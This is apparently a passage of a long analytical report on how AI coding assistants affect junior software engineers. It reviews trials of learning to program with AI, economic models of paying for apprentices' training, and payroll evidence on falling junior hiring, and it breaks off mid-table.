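A complete specification covers every case. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, designed a language in which a person writes only what the result must satisfy. To specify the maximum of a list of whole numbers, they state that the result is in the list and that no item exceeds it. An AI then writes the code and proves that it meets the specification. It must also prove that the specification allows only one answer:

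∀ *x*, *o*₁, *o*₂: pre(*x*) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₁) ∧ *q*(*x*, *o*₂) ⇒ *o*₁ = *o*₂

Here *x* is a possible input, pre(*x*) means that the input is permitted, and *q*(*x*, *o*) means that output *o* satisfies the specification. Any two outputs that satisfy it for the same input must be identical. Another proof shows that at least one such output exists, and a conventional program checks all the proofs. The AI therefore has no choice about what the program computes, so nobody needs to read the code, and a team can discard and regenerate it as it would machine code.

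Two AI models each completed all 256 proofs for three test programs. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes, at an estimated cost of $47. Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost $1,026, but it produced much faster programs. The method does not yet handle programs whose parts run at the same time and share data, and a fault in the proof checker could let bad code through.

The compiler analogy holds well for programs that Djinnlang can express. A junior engineer could skip reading the generated code for these programs, but someone must still check that the specification describes what the customer wants. The specification for Djinnlang's own compiler ran to 4,088 lines, and attempts to prove it exposed four mistakes in the draft. If *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* is right that people learn to specify programs by working with code, juniors would still need to write some.

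### COBOL's missing newcomers

Programming in COBOL, a business language from 1960, is the usual example of a trade that newcomers stopped entering while its systems stayed in use. Loynds (2026), in *This Dying Programming Language Powers Global Infrastructure*, reports that COBOL still handles most cash-machine and card transactions and that the engineers who understand it are retiring. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, explains that owners keep these systems because decades of business rules and links to other data surround the code, which makes replacing the system harder than replacing the language.

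A shortage of COBOL programmers is plausible but poorly documented. Retirements alone don't establish one, because demand for COBOL work may also be falling. Long vacancies, or pay rising faster than for other programmers, would be better evidence, but independent figures on these are hard to find. Companies that sell modernisation tools benefit from the belief that COBOL programmers are running out. IBM, for example, released COBOL Elevate in September 2026.

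COBOL is a compiled high-level language that a competent programmer can learn. But a newcomer cannot learn from a textbook why one bank's program treats a certain kind of account differently.

By late 2026, AI had made the programming language itself much less of an obstacle. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's newest models mostly passed the company's own tests and had improved substantially on COBOL and other languages with little code to learn from. But Smith considers translation only half the job, because the new program must also preserve the old one's business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily use. Suppose a program rounds interest down on accounts opened before 1987. An AI can find and translate that rule faithfully, but if nobody wrote down the reason for it, the bank still needs someone who knows whether it is a legal obligation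 or an old mistake. A team that accepts an agent's code without understanding it can face a similar problem within months, even if nobody has retired.

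## Experiments on learning to program with AI

Junior engineers can't yet rely on an AI assistant the way programmers rely on a compiler, so it matters whether learning with an assistant leaves them able to work without it. Researchers can measure this by randomly choosing which learners may use AI, then testing everyone without it.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why the unassisted test is necessary. Fan uses *Y* for the work a person produces with AI, and Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀ for the change in what that person can do without it. Suppose a student scores 40% on an unassisted test, averages 95% on AI-assisted homework for a month, and then scores 45% on a second unassisted test. Her *Y* is high, but her Δ*K* is only 5 points. If similar students who did the homework without AI gained 15 points, using AI reduced her gain by 10 points.

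### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

The best-known trial comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, and The Next Web used it as its example of never-skilling. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had used Python for more than a year and still wrote it at least weekly. None had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one task while it waits for another. For example, a program fetching a hundred web pages can request the second before the first arrives.

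After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other parts of the program ran. The second was to retrieve records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct answer to either task.

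Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code did and answer questions about Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because they didn't want to penalise mistakes in syntax, which anyone could look up.

The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in a hundred such trials (*p* = 0.010). But with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points.

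The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.391). Everyone with AI completed the second task, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. They suggest that people learned to debug by running into errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Participants could learn about Trio directly from some of these errors. If a programmer calls an asynchronous function but forgets `await`, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. To remove the warning without help, the programmer has to find out what `await` does, which the quiz tested.

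### The 17% figure and other doubts

The paper describes the 4.15-point gap as 17%, but about 15 percentage points is a safer figure, because 4.15/27 is 15.4%. The 17% can't be the drop relative to the control group's score either, because that group would then have averaged 4.15/0.17 ≈ 24.4 points, or 90%. It probably comes from Anthropic's summary of the trial, which gives the averages as 67% and 50%. However, a chart in the same summary puts the control group at about 65%, which fits the 15.4% figure. Relative to the control group's score, the AI group scored nearly a quarter lower.

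The company's summary describes the trial's participants as "mostly junior", but 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more, and only four had been coding for three years or less. Years of coding can include school and hobbies, so some of the 29 may have been new to paid work. Even so, the trial mainly shows how people who can already program learn a new library. The AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show how AI affects beginners.

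A programmer's critique, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the two groups differed in more than their access to AI. The coding platform apparently lacked code completion, a common tool that suggests the rest of a line as one types. In a pilot, people without AI lost time on basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added hints to the main trial. But losing time on syntax should have left the group without AI less time to learn Trio, and they still learned more. The objection works only if the extra struggle itself taught them something, in which case some of the benefit came from having fewer tools of any kind.

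According to the same critique, a teacher would normally test pupils again later. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, so it measured what people had just learned but not whether they retained it. They also paid participants a flat $150 and asked them to work as fast as possible. Nobody needed Trio for their job, so participants had little reason to slow down and understand it.

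Small trials can also overestimate effects. In their last pilot, with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the main trial. They had expected the pilot's estimate to be too high and planned the main trial around an effect half that size.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of 25 of the 26 AI users and sorted nearly all of them into six patterns.

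| Pattern | What people did | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
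| Growing reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, slightly better than the people who had no AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Based on these figures, juniors who ask the AI to explain things seem to lose nothing by using it.

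But Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to a pattern. People who asked about concepts may have been more curious, or may have already known more about asynchronous programming. Poor understanding could also have led to the pattern of use, since someone who doesn't understand Trio is more likely to get stuck and keep asking the AI for fixes. With two to seven people in each group, one unusual person can shift a group's average a lot.

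The people who kept asking the AI to debug took the longest and scored the lowest, even though they encountered many errors. The critique treats this as evidence against the idea that people learn from errors. The result is consistent with the narrower idea that people learn by working out the cause of an error themselves, but the trial didn't test that directly.

Retyping the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help either. The nine people who retyped it were slower than the nine who pasted it in, but their quiz scores were about the same. Making juniors retype an agent's code line by line is probably a waste of time.

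*Knowledge Markers* (2026), a paper on designing programming courses, cites a similar split observed by Sankaranarayanan, in which some novices treat the AI as a contractor who does the job and others as a consultant who explains it.

### What students remembered two days later

A trial at the University of New South Wales in Sydney tested students again after a delay, which Shen and Tamkin's trial did not. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 59 computer science students 30 minutes to complete three short programs in C, and analysed the results of 55. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could use Google with its AI features switched off. The students then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and the same ten again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

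| | With ChatGPT (29 students) | Without AI (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT group wrote much better code but remembered less about it. The gap in recall hardly changed over the two days, and Bergh and Vassar found no significant difference in how fast the groups forgot. The ChatGPT users therefore fell behind while they were working, so a revision session two days later would have to teach them things they had never learned. However, answering questions is also practice, and the first quiz may have helped both groups remember the answers for the second.

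Some of the questions covered general programming concepts, and others covered details of the student's own program. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately reproduce a line of their code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. People naturally remember less of what they didn't write, and the ChatGPT users regarded only 45% of the submitted code as their own, compared with 81% in the other group. No student had to write a new program without help, and the quiz is weaker evidence about programming skill than a quiz on finding faults in new code, because a student can forget the code from an exercise and still have learned how to write a loop.

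The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the tasks, averaging 16.4 minutes against 24.1, which may account for some of the gap in recall. Bergh and Vassar decided not to adjust for the time difference, because saving time is one of ChatGPT's effects. The result shows what happens when students get the tool and stop once they have finished. It doesn't show what they would have learned if they had spent the saved time studying the code.

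### Averages from many studies

Shen and Tamkin's results and those from Sydney suggest harm, but earlier studies, taken together, don't. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants in all. It measured effects using Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for small samples. The average effect of AI on exam scores was *g* = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so the data don't show whether AI helped or harmed overall.

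The average combines two kinds of exam. In three studies, students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and they did much better than students who had learned without it (*g* = 0.76). In the seven studies that barred AI from the exam, the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Only these unassisted exams measure learning, since an exam with AI measures Fan's *Y*. The seven studies show no sign of a large average effect in either direction, but their results are consistent with either a modest harm or a modest benefit.

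Effects can also differ widely between settings even when their average is near zero. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Shen and Tamkin's result of −0.74 is low but not extreme given that much variation. The meta-analysis could not include their result or the Sydney experiment because its search for studies ended in December 2025.

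Its evidence is also weaker than you would expect from 1,069 participants. Six of the ten studies did not assign students at random, and most involved university students or schoolchildren in courses shorter than ten weeks. Maier and colleagues rated most of the results in their full collection, which also includes results on productivity, as having a high risk of bias.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, reviewed only randomised trials with an unassisted test and a control group that had no AI. Across 14 trials in subjects from medicine to mathematics, AI raised scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). They restricted their review to students, so it leaves out Shen and Tamkin's programmers. Only three of the 14 papers are about programming, and none of the three found a clear effect on learning:

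| Trial | Learners | AI during practice | Effect on the unassisted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) | 69 novices aged 10 to 17, Python | OpenAI's Codex | −0.05 at once, 0.41 a week later |
| Bassner and colleagues (2026) | 275 university students, Java | ChatGPT or a tutor called Iris | −0.01 with ChatGPT, −0.07 with Iris |
| Lehmann and colleagues (2025) | 107 and 69 university students, Python | ChatGPT | 0.25 and 0.42 |

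Kazemitabaar's trial is the most interesting of these for the training of beginners, because its participants were beginners and it ran for ten sessions. During practice, the children with Codex, a code generator, did better by 1.67 standard deviations. On the first test without it, they scored 61.3%, almost the same as the 62.9% of those who had never had it. A week later, they were somewhat ahead at modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. Ten sessions with Codex did no visible harm in this trial. But a study of 69 children could easily miss a small effect, and they practised on exercises that adults had chosen for them, whereas a junior engineer's tasks depend on what the firm needs.

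Lehmann's two results are both positive, but neither is significant on its own. In the larger experiment, an unintended restriction stopped students from copying and pasting, which may have kept them from handing their work to ChatGPT.

### Why one trial found gains

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, though not on programming. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with or without AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the early gain may be explained by rule-breaking, which was more common in the AI group during the first test and did not occur in either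 group during the second.

The experiments may have produced opposite results partly because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets based partly on their test answers. Students with and without AI spent about the same time on the task, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same and asked them to work quickly. People have more reason to ask the AI for explanations when they expect to benefit from understanding the material than when they are in a hurry and just need the answer. No experiment has varied the incentive while keeping the task the same, so this is a guess. If it is right, a firm that judges juniors by how many tickets they close gives them the same reason to hurry that Shen and Tamkin's participants had.

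The students' chat logs fit this guess. Among those who used AI, 61% used it only to help them understand or improve their own work, 9% had it do the work for them, and the rest mostly did both. Those who had it do the work submitted the best-rated essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later, when they worked without AI. As in the Trio trial, the students chose for themselves how to use the AI, and very few handed over all the work.

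### Steering learners away from answers

Researchers have to assign how people use AI to find out whether that causes the difference. The best-known attempt, by Bastani and colleagues, took place in Turkish high-school mathematics lessons. According to Fan, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints and withheld answers did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

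Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this kind across several subjects. In four of them, learners steered towards explanations or their own effort later scored higher than those with unrestricted use of the same AI. Bassner's programming trial was an exception. Students guided through a 90-minute Java exercise by its tutor, Iris, learned no more than those who used ordinary ChatGPT. Both groups did better than the control group on the exercise itself.

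Other tools built for programming students have had mixed results. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested traces that show step by step what a program does as it runs. The traces improved students' immediate performance at TU Delft in the Netherlands, mainly on one kind of loop, but made no overall difference at a second university. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports on a system from Tsinghua University in which learners work through a realistic situation with AI agents that play different roles. These learners mastered unseen programming problems better than learners whose AI acted as an ordinary teacher. The system's makers ran the trial, which compared two forms of AI teaching and so doesn't show that either is better than learning without AI.

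Results from real courses are harder to interpret. Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, studied AI feedback on failed exercises in an online web development course. Students who had received feedback earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to solve steps of their final project. But they already differed from the other students on project steps they had started before receiving any. Only wrong answers trigger the feedback, so struggling students probably get more of it, and Mihaylova and colleagues don't claim that it caused the poorer results. They also cite a classroom experiment in which students practised with AI hints and then tried eight tasks without them. These students were less successful at first but solved the tasks faster, and the difference in success shrank as they made more attempts.

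A teacher can also change how students use an ordinary chatbot. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in a compulsory introductory course, where brief instruction helped students write prompts that better served their learning. Students took a test on paper, without AI, about six weeks after the instruction. That is a long follow-up for these experiments, though short compared with the years it takes to become a senior engineer.

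### From weeks to years

There is good evidence that, in sessions of about an hour, people can finish a programming task with AI but understand it less well than if they had done it alone. This doesn't always happen, and it seems to happen less when they also use the AI to understand the code. The maths trial provides some experimental support for this second point, but the programming evidence comes mostly from people who chose how they worked. In courses lasting several weeks, the average effect of AI on unassisted exam results is close to zero, though the evidence doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

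None of the individual trials described here gave learners a coding agent that could carry out a whole job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave people less to do. That is plausible, but a trial with GPT-4o can't show it. Newer models might also explain code better, which would help learners who ask for explanations.

No experiment has yet followed software engineers from junior to senior roles, partly because there hasn't been time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and coding agents became common later.

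Keeping the control group away from AI would be even harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI anyway, as did about 25% in the second, even though the session lasted only about an hour. A junior engineer in a control group would have to go without AI for years while colleagues used it every day and managers compared their output. Few employers or juniors would agree to this.

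A long trial also needs far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. For the Trio trial's gap of 0.738, that is about 29. A lasting difference between two groups of engineers would probably be smaller, because people can catch up on what they missed. If it were 0.2, the trial would need 400 people in each group at the end, or 800 in each at the start if half of them changed employer or dropped out. By the end of the trial, the AI they started with would be long out of date, and researchers would still have to agree on a test of senior skill.

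Records of ordinary use cannot replace such a trial. AI companies hold millions of conversations, but Fan points out that these show what people asked for and got, not what they could later do alone. Competitive programming is a partial exception, because players' ratings rise and fall with their results. Fan cites research on competitive programmers who were not assigned to use AI in any particular way. In that research, signs of heavy reliance on AI during practice predicted smaller gains in skill, but only for people who used it as a substitute for their own work.

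Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of what they can do without AI, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints or feedback. Such a study would show which kind of help teaches the most, and nobody would have to go without AI for years. But because everyone would have an assistant, it could not show whether using AI at all helps or hinders juniors' learning, or by how much.

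## Hiring of junior engineers and who pays for their training

People who cannot find a junior job have no paid work to learn from, however well they can learn with AI. Whether firms hire juniors depends partly on whether they expect to recover the cost of training them.

### Why employers hesitate to pay for training

The economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to teach general skills, meaning skills that other employers can use too. A firm that teaches an engineer to debug large programs bears the whole cost of the training. A rival can then hire the engineer by offering slightly more pay, without paying for the training.

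Apprenticeships avoid this problem because beginners work in exchange for training, though some nineteenth-century employers used apprentices mainly as cheap labour. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The fees cover the associate's salary and let the firm keep the associate long enough for them to learn. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the training, and rivals can still hire the associate away.

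### A worked example

Suppose a software firm is deciding whether to hire a junior engineer. All figures are invented, and dollar amounts are in thousands. The value of the junior's output is what the firm would otherwise pay for the same work. At the end of each year, the junior has a 20% chance of leaving.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 80 | 120 | 150 | 170 |
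| Pay | 90 | 100 | 115 | 130 |
| Senior's teaching time | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Gain or loss if the junior is still there | −40 | 5 | 30 | 40 |
| Chance that the junior is still there | 100% | 80% | 64% | 51.2% |
| Expected gain or loss | −40 | 4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Ignoring interest, the firm expects to gain about $3,700 over the four years, so hiring her is barely profitable. It recovers the first year's loss only because her pay later falls short of the value of her output, perhaps because other firms can't easily tell how good she is. If rival offers raised her pay to the full value of her output from the third year, the firm would lose $39,200. If she had a 30% chance of leaving each year, it would lose about $8,100.

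Now suppose a coding agent can do half of the first year's work and a sixth of the second year's at almost no cost. The junior does the same work as before, but it is worth only $40,000 in the first year and $100,000 in the second, because the firm could get the rest from the agent. The firm now expects to lose $52,300 on the hire. Even a much smaller change would make hiring unprofitable, because the firm loses money once the first year's output is worth less than about $76,300. The firm could break even by cutting first-year pay from $90,000 to $37,700, but few computing graduates would accept that.

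AI could also make juniors cheaper to train, for example if an AI tutor halved the cost of first-year teaching and the junior reached each later level of output a year sooner.

| Case | Expected gain or loss over four years |
|---|---|
| No AI | +$3,700 |
| Agent does some of the junior's work | −$52,300 |
| Agent, with cheaper teaching | −$37,300 |
| Agent, with cheaper teaching and faster learning | +$26,700 |
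| Agent, with cheaper teaching, faster learning and earlier pay rises | +$5,100 |

The last row assumes that rivals notice the faster progress, so the firm has to raise pay a year sooner too. Most of the benefit then goes to the engineer, but hiring is still profitable. The result depends heavily on faster learning, and the experiments on learning to program don't yet show that AI speeds up learning on average.

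### Garicano and Rayo on viable apprenticeships

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, model a beginner who works in return for training because no contract can fully cover the exchange. If the firm taught everything at once, the beginner might leave the next day, so it teaches gradually. In its most profitable plan, the firm first gives enough free training for the beginner to produce about 37% (1/e) of a fully trained worker's output. The beginner then works in return for the remaining knowledge, for longer than would be efficient.

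A simplified version shows where e comes from. Let *Y* be a trained worker's yearly output, *r* the interest rate and *T* the length of the training. The beginner receives nothing during training and keeps everything afterwards. After *t* years the beginner can produce *y*(*t*) a year, and could leave and earn that much for good, which is worth *y*(*t*)/*r*. Staying until the end is worth (*Y*/*r*) × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)). The firm teaches just fast enough to keep the two equal:

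*y*(*t*) = *Y* × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

The firm's profit is this output added up over the training period and discounted to the start, which equals *Y* × *T* × e^(−*rT*). Profit is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and the beginner then starts at *y*(0) = *Y*/e.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds an AI that does the simplest work. Its "expertise leverage ratio" is *Y*/*A*, where *A* is the output of a beginner who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio exceeds e, the usual starting point *Y*/e is already above *A*, and training is at least as profitable for the firm as before AI. If the ratio is below e, paid-for training has to start at *A* and, in the simplified version of the model, lasts ln(*Y*/*A*)/*r* years. With an interest rate of 20%, training takes five years when the ratio is above e and about three and a half when it is 2. As the AI approaches the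 level of a trained worker, the firm has almost no training left to sell.

Suppose an engineer who barely outperforms a coding agent produces $60,000 a year and a trained engineer with AI produces $200,000, a ratio of 3.3. If better agents raise the lower figure to $100,000 and the higher one doesn't change, the ratio falls to 2. The ratio would stay above about 2.72 only if better agents also raised the trained engineer's output above about $272,000. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between two effects, one shrinking the firm's profits and the other increasing them.

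A ratio above the threshold e guarantees that training stays as profitable as before, but a lower ratio doesn't prove that training loses money. The model also fits software imperfectly, because junior engineers earn substantial salaries from the start. Their employers therefore gain less from training them than the firm in the model does, but pay also has more room to fall.

Several remedies would shift part of the training cost away from the firm. Kellogg Insight mentions government grants or loans, and agreements that trained workers will accept lower pay for an extended period. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes that firms give juniors a share of the work AI cannot yet do and have them do it unaided, accepting lower quality in the meantime. The firm would still face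 Becker's problem, since a rival can hire the juniors afterwards.

### Learning from a less skilled senior

Juniors could lose out even if all of them find jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. Each expert needs several novices, because machines can do only some of the routine tasks. Novices have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the most they can offer a top expert is to work for free.

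When machines take over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Those who lose their places with the best experts move to weaker ones, learn less and later become weaker teachers. Output rises at once and then grows more slowly. After *t* generations, output with the new machines, divided by output without them, is

(*m*/*h*)^Δ × (1 − Δ/*n*)^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/*n*)^(θ*t*)

where *m*/*h* is a machine's productivity relative to a novice's, *n* is the number of novices per expert beforehand, Δ is the reduction in that number, and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide illustrates this with *m*/*h* = 2, *n* = 1.7, Δ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5. These values raise output by 68% at first. The advantage then shrinks by 16% a generation and is gone after three. They are an illustration, not a forecast.

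Ide also shows when the harm would not occur. If machines save experts enough supervision time to run more projects, the best experts may end up with more novices than before. Automating tasks that teach nothing also doesn't harm learning, which could apply to boilerplate that a junior engineer has already written many times. Some evidence supports the assumption that it matters who a junior works with. Ide cites research at a large company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Nobody has yet tracked whether AI is moving juniors to weaker teachers.

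In both models, the problem arises because beginners have no other way to pay for training. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) find in *Immiserizing Automation* that automating junior tasks can reduce the supply of experienced workers even when people can borrow freely. In their model, automation lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. When automation is barely worth adopting, seniors gain about a dollar for each dollar juniors lose. People value a dollar now more than one later in life, so fewer choose careers that begin with junior work, and the economy's long-run output falls. If automation is productive enough, the gains outweigh this loss.

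### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best current employment figures come from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million of the employees ADP pays each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

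The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before, so dismissals and resignations do not explain it. In the worked example, a firm could keep hiring juniors if they accepted much lower pay, but in these data base pay hardly changed, even for new recruits.

The decline in employment was largest in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment held steady or grew where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' work, but the pattern doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

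Ide cites a study of individual firms by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who used American résumés and job advertisements. They found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, while senior employment was unaffected. As with CNC machines, some of the difference may come from whatever led firms to adopt the technology. Ide also mentions studies with different results. One found employment gains for younger workers, and a Danish study found little measurable effect on earnings even though chatbots had spread widely.

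### Other explanations for the decline

At about the same time, interest rates rose (from March 2022), employers were recovering from the pandemic, and remote work had spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

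| Allowing for | Relative fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

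*Hiring during the pandemic* explains part of the longer decline. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022, and the rest took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates these figures every month, says that the declines before 2024 probably had causes other than AI.

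Remote work and outsourcing could also hurt juniors by making them harder to teach or easier to replace with people abroad. But young workers in jobs exposed to AI also fell behind where the work can't be done from home, as with bank tellers. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that working from home accounts for much more of the pattern than the payroll data suggest.

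Adjusting for *education* halves the estimate, the largest change of the three adjustments. Graduates may have suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the estimate falls to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

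A general slowdown in hiring would hurt young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. The ADP payroll data may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources almost agree, at 21 and 23 points.

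### Software jobs

In 2022, American firms also lost the right to deduct the full cost of software development immediately, which made engineers more expensive to employ in the short run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the gap is nearly the same when they exclude computer occupations and only slightly smaller when they exclude technology firms.

Leaving out computer occupations shows that other young workers also fell behind, but it doesn't show why junior engineers did. The tax change and earlier overhiring could explain most of the fall in junior software jobs without affecting the results for bookkeepers and receptionists.

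In the October 2026 update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen a lot since November 2022, while it had fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups and risen among older ones. This fits the view that AI replaces beginners' work, but a firm that stops recruiting for any reason also ends up with fewer young developers.

The ADP data overrepresents large firms, so some junior jobs may have moved to new or small firms that it misses. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Evidence on particular employers is also mostly anecdotal. Silicon Continent cites a technology executive whose company had stopped hiring software engineers below a level that usually requires three to seven years' experience. It also cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles by SignalFire, an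 investment firm, which found that hiring of new graduates had fallen 25%. Garicano himself calls such trends the weakest type of evidence about AI's role.

In Asriyan and colleagues' model, fewer people choose a career when its junior jobs pay less. A scarcity of first jobs could put students off computing in the same way. If later employment figures show few junior engineers, it may then be harder to tell whether firms don't want them or can't find them.

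### How much of the decline is due to AI

AI probably accounts for some of the decline in junior software jobs since 2024, given the timing, the ages affected and the concentration in work that people hand over to AI. But nobody can say what share. The estimates of 18 and 8 points aren't specific to software, and they describe differences between occupations rather than the effect of AI, which could be less than 8 points.

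### Why a shortage of seniors would come later

Even a large fall in junior hiring would leave the number of senior engineers unchanged for years. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior engineers, who each work at that level for 25 years. Every year 40 retire and 40 others replace them. If firms hire a quarter fewer juniors from 2023, and a junior takes seven years to become a senior, there are still 40 new seniors a year through 2029. From 2030 there are 30 a year, and by the end of 2034 the country is 50 seniors short, or 5%.

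If AI has reduced the need for seniors by 5% in the meantime, nobody will notice a shortage. Otherwise, firms will have to compete for the remaining seniors and may start hiring more juniors, but any extra juniors they hire in 2035 won't be seniors until 2042.

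## What junior engineers practise at work with AI

Firms still hire some juniors, who learn mostly from the tasks their employers give them. By 2026, juniors did much of this work with AI. The evidence on how this changes what they practise comes mainly from interviews and surveys.

### A day with a coding agent

Suppose the online shop wants to let customers change the delivery address after ordering, and a junior engineer takes the ticket. She describes the change to a coding agent, which searches the code and proposes a plan. She alters one step and approves it. Twenty minutes later the agent has changed nine files and written tests. One test fails, and the agent fixes the code before she works out what was wrong. She asks it to explain an unfamiliar function, tries the new page and submits the change for review. She has started on two other tickets by the time a senior colleague asks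 what happens if the courier has already collected the parcel. She doesn't know, because the answer depends on the shop's contract with the courier, so they discuss it.

Without AI, the same ticket might have taken her a week.

| Task | Without AI | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
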